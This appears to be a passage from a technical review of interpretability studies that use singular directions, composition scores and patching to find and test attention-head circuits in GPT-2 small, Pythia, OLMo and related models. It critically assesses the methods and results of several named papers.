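Merullo and colleagues also tried to recover the IOI circuit without running the model. They started from component 7.9.6, a known inhibition component, and looked for heads that composed strongly with it in either direction. Heads from the IOI circuit stood out much more clearly than with whole-head scores.

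The main text describes this as recovering almost the full circuit, but an appendix calls it "a large chunk". Recovery was judged by eye, with no threshold for including a head and no count of false positives. The search also depended on a component that earlier patching had helped to identify. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that someone with only the weights could have found the circuit.

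A component can have a high composition score but little effect on the inhibition score. In a search for other inputs to name mover 9.9, component 8.3.0 had the strongest composition score, yet head 8.3 isn't in the IOI circuit, and removing the component changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01.

Head 8.3 seems to have another function. Merullo and colleagues gave the model sentences in which a noun came before a verb, such as "book" before "reading". The head gave the noun about 35% of its attention when it was a likely object of the verb and about 5% when it was not. They suggest that head 8.3 directs head 9.9 towards relevant words. However, adding a large multiple of the 8.3.0 direction raised head 9.9's average attention to those words only from 9% to 12%. The results were also inconsistent across examples, so head 8.3's function remains uncertain.

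The inhibition result seems to extend beyond GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues used path patching on Pythia-160M and found one inhibition head, 6.6, which acts on a mover head mainly through component 6.6.2. Adding the fully trained component to earlier checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

### Learning which directions to keep

Composition scores depend on knowing which pair of heads to examine. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, instead searched all of GPT-2 small for directions that affect the output on a task. They decomposed the QK and OV matrices of every head and both weight matrices of every MLP layer. Each singular direction k received a mask mₖ between 0 and 1. For OV and MLP matrices, the masked output is

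output = Σₖ σₖuₖ [mₖ(vₖ · x) + (1 − mₖ)(vₖ · x corrupted)]

Here x is the input in the masked run, and x corrupted is the corresponding input saved from a corrupted run. A direction with a mask of 1 uses the value from the masked run, and a direction with a mask of 0 uses the corrupted value, which amounts to noising that one direction. In QK matrices, masked-out directions are removed instead of replaced, because combining clean and corrupted attention scores could give misleading patterns.

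The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

KL(full model, masked model) + λ Σₖ mₖ

The first term penalises changes in the output and the second penalises keeping directions. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Ahmad and colleagues counted a direction as kept if its final mask was above 0.01.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
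|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

In the gender pronoun task, the model completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which the masked and full models give the same top answer.

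The IOI and pronoun results show that the model can do these tasks reasonably well with most directions corrupted or removed. But GPT-2 small has about 37,000 directions by this count, so keeping 8.7% still leaves roughly 3,200, which is far too many to interpret one by one.

The low exact match on greater-than is hard to interpret because many years are valid answers to each prompt, so the model's top choice could change and still be correct. Ahmad and colleagues report no accuracy for the task, so we can't tell how often the masked model still gives a later year.

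### Why a large singular value can be irrelevant

Ahmad and colleagues report that the learned selections had substantially lower KL divergence than random selections or selections of the directions with the largest singular values. The pronoun task shows how a direction with a large singular value can be irrelevant. Both directions in this table write towards feminine words such as "her" and "herself".

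| Direction | Singular value | Average activation, "he" prompts | Average activation, "she" prompts | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in head 11.7 | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.00001 |
| Largest in head 10.9 | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 1.00 |

To compare the directions, we can multiply each singular value by the difference between the two activations. The direction in head 11.7 changes the output by 22.07 × 0.019 = 0.42, while the one in head 10.9 changes it by 9.15 × 0.925 = 8.46. The second direction distinguishes the two kinds of prompt about 20 times as strongly, even though its singular value is less than half as large.

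The direction in head 11.7 has a mask near zero because its value is nearly the same on both kinds of prompt, so replacing the clean value with a corrupted one changes very little. The direction may still raise the logits of feminine words on every prompt, and deleting it could have a larger effect. Like other forms of patching, the masks don't detect whatever the clean and corrupted prompts have in common.

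Ahmad and colleagues tested the selected gender directions by replacing their activations with the average for the opposite gender and adding the resulting change to the final residual stream. They also multiplied this change by various factors.

| Factor | "He" answers that became "she" | "She" answers that became "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

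The interventions that Ahmad and colleagues describe as flipping the model's predictions with perfect accuracy do so only when the change is amplified. A large enough push towards "her" in the final residual stream will almost certainly produce a feminine answer. The unamplified result is more informative because it uses activations of normal size. On "she" prompts, the unamplified intervention lowered the logit difference from 2.84 to 1.01, so the directions account for much of the preference, but intervening on them is usually not enough to reverse it.

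### Reading the directions inside a head

The masks also identify individual directions within known heads. Ahmad and colleagues examined the QK matrix of name mover 9.6 and numbered its directions from 1.

| Direction | Mask | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | The first token, with values 20 to 25 times those of later tokens |
| 7 | 0.64 | Names (3.52 on average) as opposed to actions such as "went" (−4.44) |
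| 28 | 0.97 | Names, especially when they first occur |

Direction 28 has the highest mask of the three, although 27 directions in the head have larger singular values. Its label is only approximate, because the direction doesn't cleanly separate names from other words. In one example, the first "Kevin" scored 5.22 and the second 2.07, but "and" scored between 2.92 and 3.85.

Other labels have weaker support. Ahmad and colleagues describe direction 20 in name mover 10.0 as favouring the indirect object, but it did so in only 54 to 59% of cases, where a random choice between the two names would give 50%. Directions with nearly equal singular values can also mix, so a label may describe a blend of two functions.

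Even a direction with a clear pattern may be unnecessary. On the greater-than task, the answer must exceed the start year's last two digits. Direction 26 of head 9.1 gave those digits its highest score in 90.9% of prompts, but its mask was only 0.00003. Direction 31 did the same in every prompt and had a mask of 1. The optimisation kept direction 31 but not direction 26, perhaps because direction 26 was redundant.

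Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't establish what each direction causes. The masks show that a set of directions can together approximately reproduce the output, but another set might do so equally well. They suggest activation patching as a more direct test of individual directions.

### Splitting an attention score on one prompt

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) used singular directions to trace the IOI circuit without a corrupted prompt. They started from the split described earlier, in which a head's score for a pair of tokens is a sum of 64 terms, one for each channel of the head's QK matrix.

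To separate signal from noise, the method discards the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. Suppose the terms are 10, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, for a total score of 15. The last four add up to −1, so the method discards them. Also discarding the 6 would raise that sum to 5, so the method keeps 10 and 6.

This usually left 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three. The channels were fairly consistent from prompt to prompt. Across 256 IOI prompts, S-inhibition head 8.6 relied on about six channels whenever it attended strongly to a token. Previous token head 4.11 used mainly one, presumably because recognising the preceding position takes only one direction. Duplicate token head 3.0 used many, which makes sense for a head that has to compare whole tokens.

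Name mover 9.9 used 12 channels in at least 100 cases each. A token's strength along the corresponding 12 directions cleanly separated names from other words.

Scores were also sparse on ordinary text, so the pattern isn't specific to IOI. Cancelling terms again make heads look sparser than they are. Franco and Crovella note that the negative terms are important for determining when a head does not attend to a token.

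### Tracing upstream and testing the connections

The kept channels show what to look for in earlier heads. If an earlier head adds the vector o to the attending token, its contribution to the later head's score is

contribution = Σₖ √σₖ (uₖ · o), summed over the kept channels

The formula for the token that receives the attention uses vₖ instead of uₖ. Franco and Crovella kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied at least 70% of the total contribution, then did the same for each of those heads. They considered only heads that put more than half their attention on one token, and ignored attention to the first token.

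With all 64 channels, the inputs to the name movers were mostly noise, and the known connections were not apparent. With only the kept channels, S-inhibition head 8.6 stood out as an input to both 9.9 and 10.0, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 stood out as inputs to 9.9.

Franco and Crovella built a graph from all 256 prompts, starting at the three name movers. When they kept only the most frequent connections, 21 heads remained, including 11 of the 16 IOI circuit heads that the method could have found. The other ten may be mistakes or heads that earlier searches missed. Head 2.8, for example, attends to the verb "gave" and feeds heads 4.11 and 8.6. Removing its outgoing signals affected performance, so it probably contributes.

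They tested individual connections by subtracting the signal from the earlier head's output or adding an extra copy of it. Removing a signal almost always lowered the logit difference, and adding a copy usually raised it. The interventions typically changed the length of the residual stream vector by less than 1%, so they are less likely to have worked by pushing the model into an unnatural state.

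Name mover 9.6 was an exception. When Franco and Crovella removed signals only from the input to this head, its attention score fell as expected but the logit difference rose. A signal can therefore cause a head to attend to a token without helping the model give the right answer. Tracing attention alone can't show whether a signal helps, so they had to measure the output to find the exception.

### Separate circuits for separate prompts

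A circuit from averaged patching results can hide differences between prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, refined the tracing method to give a circuit for each prompt from a single forward pass. Their method, ACC++, works as follows for each head that attends strongly to a token:

1. Split the head's input into the outputs of earlier components, and split each of those along the singular directions of the head's QK matrix. Each pair of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
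2. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
3. Remove the candidates in order until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates form the signals in the circuit.
4. Repeat the process for the heads that wrote those signals.

Unlike earlier versions, ACC++ measures attention after the softmax. A signal that raises the scores of all tokens equally has no effect on where the head attends, so ACC++ can leave it out. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the average circuit shrank from 639 connections under the previous version to 154. In Gemma-2 2B, it shrank from 7,086 to 215.

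ACC++ also works with rotary position embeddings, which many newer models use. These embeddings rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the usual QK matrix no longer describes the whole attention score. ACC++ applies the rotations to the token vectors instead, so each head still has a single matrix to decompose.

Most of the signals used a single singular direction. Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe each signal from text in which it was strong, and a language model to judge whether the description fitted other examples. By this test, 63% of signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A description only has to fit strong examples better than random ones, so a signal can pass with a fairly loose description.

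The circuits varied with the prompt. In GPT-2 small, they formed two groups according to which name came first, while in Pythia-160M they formed smaller groups according to the wording of the sentence.

The two groups in GPT-2 share many components and signals, but name mover 9.9 receives very different signals at the final "to" in each. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". When the right answer is the first name, this cue doesn't help, and the descriptions instead refer to more general features of sentence structure.

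Franco and colleagues interpret this as two mechanisms for the same task. The signals that head 9.9 receives at "to" point in roughly opposite directions in the two groups. We would expect this from Merullo and colleagues' results, where opposite ends of one direction made the head avoid the first or the second name. Part of the difference may therefore come from one channel carrying two values, although the sets of connections also differ.

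They also traced translated IOI prompts in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so the same components can receive different signals in different languages. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, but four languages are weak evidence of a general pattern.

The evidence that these signals cause attention is strong, but it partly follows from the method, since ACC++ selects signals by checking that removing them lowers the attention weight. To test separately whether the signals affect the answer, Franco and colleagues ablated subsets of them on IOI. This often had a measurable effect on performance, while hardly changing the residual stream. The circuits are also incomplete, because ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

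### Heads that favour facts over copied text

Singular directions can also help characterise heads outside the IOI task. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, studied prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can either copy "Indonesian" or recall "English". In GPT-2 small, they focused on heads 10.7 and 11.10, which favour the factual answer and are the negative name movers of the IOI circuit.

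Campregher and colleagues read the output directions of a head's OV matrix as lists of tokens to find out what subject matter the head deals with. An earlier study used this method on heads in Pythia-1.4B and found mostly words related to geography, and those heads generalised poorly to facts from other subject areas. Campregher and colleagues likewise conclude that the behaviour of such heads depends on the subject area, and that heads are more specialised in larger models.

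These readings can show which words a head is able to affect, but not whether it promotes or suppresses them, because the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary.

Campregher and colleagues therefore multiplied the heads' attention to the false answer by 5 or 10, which made GPT-2 give the factual answer more often. But when the prompt contained the correct fact, strengthening the heads could suppress that too. The heads therefore seem to suppress copying in general rather than specifically recognise falsehoods, which also explains why they lower the logit of "Mary" on IOI prompts.

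## Finding components from weights or activation statistics, then testing them by intervention

Path patching identified which IOI heads to decompose. Researchers can also start from a model's weights or activation statistics, then test the components they find by intervention. This approach needs no prompt pair at the start and can find components that nobody was looking for. But many heads have aligned weights or correlated activity without forming a circuit, so the results depend heavily on the quality of the final test.

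### Scoring every connection in seven models

Wang's communication map is the most complete search of this kind. Wang computed the composition score between every component and every later component that can read its output, counting each head, each neuron and each of the matrices that handle tokens and positions as a component. There are about 633 million such pairs in GPT-2 small and 134 billion in Pythia-6.9B, the smallest and largest of the seven models. The calculation avoids multiplying full-sized matrices, so it takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer GPU.

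Wang compared the score of each pair of heads with the scores it would have if one head's directions were rotated at random while all gains stayed the same:

z = (C² − 1/d) / √Var(C²)

The mean and variance under random rotation have exact formulas, given earlier, so this step needs no simulation. How far a score is above chance can depend greatly on the heads' participation ratios. In GPT-2 small, a score of 0.043 is about 16 standard deviations above chance if both heads have a participation ratio of 50, but only 1.5 above if both have a ratio of 5.

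The table shows the share of head pairs at least two standard deviations above or below chance.

| Model | Keys, above / below | Queries, above / below | Values, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

In each trained model, 70–89% of head pairs score at least two standard deviations from chance, averaged over the three types of composition. Pairs that score below chance use directions closer to orthogonal than random ones. These pairs are especially common in value composition, and Wang does not explain why. In Pythia-160m, scores above chance appeared within the first thousand training steps, while most scores below chance developed later.

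Individual neurons are also connected more often than expected by chance. In GPT-2 small, 2,066 pairs of neurons have a cosine of at least 0.5 between the direction one neuron writes and the direction the other reads. Random directions would give essentially no such pairs. On ordinary text, the activations of the paired neurons had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

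### From scores to communities

Random rotation is a poor standard for choosing connections because nearly half of GPT-2 small's head pairs are well above it. To find the exceptional ones, Wang compared each pair with others of the same composition type and the same distance in layers:

z = (C − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of scores from their group's median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when scores follow a normal distribution. Suppose the pairs in one group have a median score of 0.040 and a scaled MAD of 0.003. With a threshold of about three, which is typical for GPT-2 small, a pair would need a score of about 0.049 to be selected. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would have removed 61% of the selected connections, because the strongest pairs increase the standard deviation.

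Wang set the threshold to keep the false discovery rate at 5% or less, which left 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections between heads. A false discovery here is a selected connection that is ordinary for its group, so the rate does not measure how many of the selected connections the model uses.

A standard clustering algorithm then divided the graph into five communities of 19 to 38 heads. One community, with 30 heads, contained the five heads with the strongest induction behaviour (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10) and name movers 9.6 and 9.9. These seven heads stayed together in all ten runs of the algorithm with different random seeds. Five heads picked at random would all fall in the same community about 0.15% of the time. In the map, previous token head 4.11 also ranked first among the heads that write to the keys of each induction head.

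This is good evidence that the weights show the connections in the induction circuit. But Wang chose which community to test by looking for the known induction heads, so the weights alone didn't show that that community was responsible for copying.

### Freezing the community

To test the community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and measured

copying gain = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second block

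In GPT-2 small this is 12.61 − 0.21 = 12.40 nats. Wang then froze heads by replacing each one's attention-weighted value vector with its average over prompts and positions. A frozen head still writes its average output but carries no information about the current prompt. For comparison, Wang froze five random sets of heads with the same number in each layer.

| Frozen heads | Number | Copying gain destroyed | Median for random sets | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
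|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | +0.09 |
| Previous token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | +0.03 |
| The remaining 24 | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | +0.21 |
| Community without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | +0.31 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | +0.51 |

The whole community's large effect is partly expected, since it includes five heads already known to copy. The result for the other 25 heads is more informative, because it shows that copying also depends on some heads in the community that don't look like induction heads.

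Freezing head 4.11 and the remaining 24 heads together removes far more of the gain than the sum of their separate effects. This is the OR pattern described earlier. Some of the 24 probably take over the function of head 4.11 when it is frozen, so noising heads one at a time would have made both head 4.11 and the group of 24 look unimportant. There are too many possible groups to patch them all, and finding groups from weights can help narrow the search.

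Wang repeated the test on five more models, with mixed results:

- In GPT-2 medium, freezing a community of 47 heads destroyed 93.4% of the gain, compared with 2.0% for random sets and 4.7% for the five strongest induction heads. This is a clear replication.
- In Pythia-160m, the community destroyed 86.2% and random sets with matching layers destroyed 27.4%.
- In GPT-2 large, the community had 184 heads and destroyed 108.5%, meaning that the repeated block became harder to predict than the first. Random sets destroyed over 20%, and freezing the community raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats.
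- In GPT-Neo-125M, random sets with matching layers destroyed 97.1%, so the test says almost nothing about the community.
- In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads and destroyed 97.1%. Random sets with matching layers destroyed 90.5%, but about half of their heads had to come from the community itself. Random sets of outside heads destroyed only 2.9%, but they didn't match its layers.

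The map can also pick out neurons. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly they write to the five induction heads. Freezing the top 100 removed less than 1% of the copying gain, and freezing the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons in the same layers. Support for copying therefore seems to be spread across many neurons.

All of these tests remove components, so they don't directly test the connections in the map. A community may matter because of what its heads do individually, rather than because they communicate along those connections. Path patching could test a sample of the selected connections against unselected ones of the same type and distance.

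### Deleting two directions

Wang also used the map to look for directions in the residual stream that copying depends on:

1. For each matrix X through which a head, the embeddings or the unembedding reads or writes, compute XXᵀ and divide it by its trace, so that every matrix has equal weight. Add up the results.
2. Take the ten eigenvectors of the sum with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions that the matrices collectively use most.
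3. Keep the two that align most strongly with position information relative to token information.
4. Subtract these two directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the unembedding.

Step 3 uses prior knowledge that induction depends on position. In Pythia-160m, deleting the two directions chosen by position destroyed 95.8% of the copying gain, while deleting the two with the largest eigenvalues destroyed only 46%. Pythia models have no position embeddings, so Wang had to estimate the position information from activations on random tokens. For these models, the method doesn't rely on weights alone.

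The next table compares the map's directions with the top two principal components of the activations on ordinary text and with the top two principal directions of the position information. Each cell gives the share of the copying gain that was destroyed and the rise in loss on ordinary text.

| Model | Map's directions | Activation components | Position components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / +1.6 | 87.4% / +7.0 | 31.3% / +0.4 |
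| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / +3.4 | 88.5% / +7.7 | 2.3% / +0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / +1.3 | 86.6% / +3.4 | 2.0% / +0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% / +8.1 | 42.0% / +3.8 | 32.1% / +4.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / +9.7 | 78.0% / +7.2 | 87.9% / +6.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / +8.6 | 84.5% / +8.2 | 68.1% / +9.3 |

The map's only clear advantage over the activation and position components was its consistency across models. Deleting its directions had a large effect in all six models, while deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3% of the gain. Wang left out GPT-Neo-125M because deleting random directions in that model destroyed 60–98% of the gain. In GPT-2 medium and large, deleting the activation components destroyed more of the gain than deleting the map's directions. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the position components worked slightly better than deleting the map's directions and harmed performance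 on ordinary text less.

The losses on ordinary text make it hard to claim that the deletion selectively removes copying. A model that guessed uniformly among about 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. In the Pythia models, the deletion adds 8.1 to 9.7 nats to the original loss, so these models can no longer predict ordinary text with any success and have probably lost most other abilities along with copying.

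The evidence for selectivity is stronger in the GPT-2 models, where the map's directions did much less damage to ordinary text than the activation components did. Some damage is expected because ordinary text contains repetition. But freezing the 30-head community in GPT-2 small destroyed slightly more of the copying gain and raised the loss by only 0.51 nats. If losing copying raises the loss by roughly that much, about two thirds of the 1.6 nats comes from damage to something else.

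Wang also points out that the loss on the first random block changed little in the GPT-2 models. This shows that the gain fell because copying stopped, not because the first block became easier to predict. It is only weak evidence that other abilities survived, since the model couldn't predict random tokens in the first place.

### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that composition scores give too much weight to a few strong directions. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores gains and measures only how far two subspaces overlap. Let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis for the 64 dimensions that an earlier head writes to, and let U′ be one for the 64 dimensions that a later head's queries, keys or values read from. Then

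PK = ‖UᵀU′‖² = cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ₆₄

θ₁ is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions orthogonal to those already used. The score is 64 for identical subspaces, 0 for orthogonal ones, and 3 for subspaces that share exactly three directions and are otherwise orthogonal. For random subspaces in GPT-2 small, the average is 64²/768 = 5.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

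Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked head pairs by each score and checked how many of the highest-ranked heads belonged to known IOI classes. They used 36 labelled heads, including some from outside the original circuit that had strong previous token or induction behaviour. The area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over queries, keys and values, was 0.395 for the projection kernel and 0.265 for the composition score. A random ranking should score about 0.25, since a quarter of the heads are labelled. The projection kernel also beat the composition score in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190). But for values in GPT-2 small, two general measures of matrix similarity did better than either.

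This comparison tests whether a ranking finds labelled heads, not whether it finds the right connections, because a labelled head counts as a success even if it has no effect on the head it is paired with. The projection kernel also gave low scores to some known connections. For example, those from the duplicate token and induction heads to the keys of the S-inhibition heads were not among the 30 highest-scoring pairs for keys.

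The ranking highlighted head 4.7, which has strong connections to many earlier and later heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it attends mostly to its own position. Since the residual stream already carries information forward at each position, it isn't clear what such a head adds. Ablating or patching it would show whether the model depends on it.

### Why composition scores gave conflicting results

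Merullo and colleagues found that whole-head composition scores were little help in distinguishing connected IOI heads from random pairs. Wang used the same score to make a map, but recovered the connections between the previous token head and the induction heads.

Standardising the scores explains part of the difference, because the spread expected by chance varies from pair to pair. Typical scores also differ between composition types and layer distances, so raw scores reflect all these effects as well as any real connection.

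But standardising can't be the whole explanation. Wang's selection subtracts the same median from every score in a group of the same type and distance, then divides by the same spread, so the order of pairs within the group doesn't change. A connected pair that scores lower than many unconnected pairs in its group will still score lower than them afterwards.

The number of directions the signal uses probably matters more. The inhibition signal needs only one direction, which hardly affects an average over 64 directions, while the signal from a previous token head is spread over many and so shows up in a whole-head score. This also fits Yamagiwa and colleagues' finding that raw composition scores detected some links between previous token and induction heads, even though the scores did poorly on the labelled heads overall.

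Merullo and colleagues also needed the score to identify particular connections, while the other study used it to find communities, which can be roughly right even if many of their connections are wrong. Differences in how the studies prepared the weights may have contributed too, since Yamagiwa and colleagues report that standard simplifications of the weights substantially change composition scores.

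### Clusters of heads that are active together

Xu started from activation statistics instead. For each of 2,000 examples, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any token at the position being tested, and classified the head as focused if that weight was above the head's own median. Xu then estimated how strongly each head's state predicted every other head's state after accounting for the remaining heads, and applied spectral clustering to these links. Spectral clustering groups items using eigenvectors of a matrix built from their links, so it also uses a spectrum, but not the singular values of weights or activations.

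Xu clustered the heads without using labels, but used earlier labels of their attention patterns to choose the number of clusters and to help decide which cluster to test. Xu's test, called closure, was to set the output of every head in the cluster to zero and do the same for five random sets of equal size. The cluster passed if removing it increased the loss, lowered the accuracy and lowered the logit of the right token, with at least one of these effects clearly outside the range for the random sets.

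| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Mean change for random sets | Change in right token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, ordinary | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, ordinary | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, ordinary | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |

The two dense models, Pythia and OLMo, passed on both kinds of text, but the synthetic tests are weak evidence. The model had to repeat a random token that followed an earlier random token, and OLMo was right only 1% of the time before any heads were removed. The clusters' effects on loss on these tests were only about two standard deviations above those of the random sets.

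On ordinary text, removing the OLMo cluster lowered accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, and its effect on loss was 36 standard deviations above the random sets. That figure is so large partly because the five random sets happened to give very similar results. The cluster's ten heads were all in the first two layers, while the random heads came from any layer. Removing early heads may do more damage in general, so random sets from the same two layers would have been a fairer comparison.

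Xu recommends the right token's logit as the main measure, but a fall in one logit means little by itself. The loss is

loss = log Σ exp(all logits) − logit of the right token

In Pythia on ordinary text, the right token's logit fell by 3.00 but the loss rose by only 0.05, so the log-sum-exp of the logits must have fallen by 2.95. Lower logits for other tokens offset nearly all of the drop. Xu interprets this as later layers making up for the missing heads, but an equal downward shift in every logit would look the same and wouldn't change any probabilities. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the cluster probably matters, but the logit result of 52 standard deviations greatly overstates the evidence.

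### The cluster that failed

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the MLP weights. On ordinary text, clusters fitted to all 2,000 examples matched the heads' labels about as well as chance, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.006 (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance). Xu suspected that different routes through the model involve different groups of heads, and so divided the examples into four groups by their routing and fitted clusters to each group separately.

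One group of 637 examples gave an index of 0.191. To check whether any division into four would produce an index this high, Xu divided the examples at random ten times. The highest index in each division averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151. The routing therefore seems to reveal real structure in which heads are active together.

But removing the 22-head cluster found in this group lowered the loss by 0.65 nats on the same examples and by 1.25 nats on the others. Removing random sets of heads also lowered the loss, but by much less. Accuracy on the group hardly changed. The cluster failed as a circuit for these examples, even though its structure was statistically real. Heads can be active together because they respond to the same input, without jointly contributing anything useful to the output.

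Xu says that no measure showed the predicted damage on the selected group, but the right token's logit fell by 1.52, which counts as damage by the test's own criteria. That drop is still not enough to support the cluster, because the loss also fell. The log of the summed exponentials must therefore have dropped by about 2.17, more than offsetting the lower logit.

Xu acknowledges that setting outputs to zero is a drastic intervention and that activation patching might give a different result. Zeroing also removes a head's constant output, which later layers may rely on. Wang's method of freezing heads at their average output avoids this problem, so it would help test whether the failure came from what the cluster does or from how Xu removed it.

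Selecting heads by their attention patterns can also miss heads that matter. After 2 billion training tokens, the OLMo heads that would later attend mainly to the first token didn't yet favour it. But removing them lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads did.

### What matched prompts would add

Wang's and Xu's tests freeze, zero or delete components. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on something those components provided, but this could be a general function that many behaviours rely on. Patching between matched prompts changes only what differs between them, so it can test a narrower claim.

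For the copying community, the clean prompt could contain "A B" followed later by "A", where A and B are random tokens. The corrupted prompt would have a different token, C, in place of B. If patching the community's corrupted outputs into the clean run makes the model answer C, the community carries information about which token to copy, or about something that determines it. Patching its clean outputs into the corrupted run would test whether they are enough to make the model answer B. If they aren't, the community may still be necessary but depend on information from heads outside it.

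A different pair of prompts could test Wang's claim that the two-dimensional subspace carries position information. The second prompt would have the same tokens and length as the first, but with "A B" in another place. Patching only the two directions would then show whether later heads attend to the wrong position. The patched subspace would hold values that occur on real prompts, whereas deletion removes its content before every layer. Patching would therefore avoid much of the damage that makes the deletion results hard to interpret, although combining the patched directions with the rest of the activation could still create an unnatural state.

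In Xu's tests, patching would also keep whatever the cluster writes on both prompts, including any constant output. Measuring the logit difference between two answers would cancel out a general shift in the logits. For OLMoE, the two prompts should be routed similarly, because otherwise the patch's effect could partly come from differences in which MLP weights are active.

A null result from a single pair of prompts wouldn't be conclusive. For example, if both prompts put "A B" in the same place, patching the position subspace should have no effect, even if the model depends on that subspace.

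### Can spectra shorten a patching search?

Researchers could save time by using a spectrum to rule out components before patching. If they keep a fraction f of the heads, the number of connections between heads falls to roughly f² of the original. Keeping 30% of the heads would leave about 9% of the connections. This only helps if the remaining heads include those in the circuit, because patching won't find heads that have already been ruled out.

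Xu's earlier recipe is meant as a quick filter of this kind. Screening attention patterns with a low threshold left 21–38% of the heads for closer study. Filtering by the spectral ranking instead would have excluded most of the induction heads that mattered in Pythia-410m.

Wang's selection would reduce the connections between heads in GPT-2 small to 3.7% of the total, but Wang didn't run a patching search restricted to those connections. The projection kernel gives some known IOI connections low scores, so a strict filter based on weights would probably miss part of a circuit. No one has tried the proposed classes of QK spectra as a filter either.

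Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, come closer by using spectra to rank components and then testing the ranking with patching. Their method, spectral circuit analysis, computes how the task loss changes with each of the model's weights, averages these gradients over several paraphrases of each prompt, and stacks the averages into a matrix. Singular value decomposition then finds the directions that account for 95% of the squared gradients in each layer's attention weights or MLP weights.

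Each head or MLP matrix gets the score

importance = consistency of its block × its share of the block's main directions

A block is either all the heads or both MLP matrices in one layer. Its consistency is the length of the average gradient after scaling each prompt's gradient to length 1. Two gradients pointing the same way give 1, two at right angles give 0.71, and two opposite ones give 0. A component's share measures how much of the main directions lies in its own weights, adjusted for how many weights it has.

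Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of edge attribution patching and its variants on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit. The ranking needs no matched prompt pairs, but they are still needed to test it, because the test replaced the highest-ranked components with corrupted activations and measured how quickly the model's performance changed.

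The score has some limitations as a filter. It uses only each head's value and output weights, so it doesn't directly measure the importance of the weights that decide where the head attends. Every direction that passes the 95% cutoff also counts equally towards a component's share. If one direction accounts for 90% of the squared gradients and another for 6%, both have the same influence on which heads rank highest.

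Zhang and colleagues present the benefit as less supervision rather than fewer patching runs. No 2026 study yet seems to measure how much patching a spectrum saves. Such a study would have to compare the total compute needed to find equally faithful and complete circuits with and without a spectrum, including the compute used to calculate the spectrum and check a sample of the rejected components. The spectrum would also need to beat attribution patching, which already estimates the effect of every head using about as much compute as four forward passes. A map computed from weights might still be worthwhile because researchers can reuse it for every task and it can suggest groups of substitute heads that single-head patching would miss.
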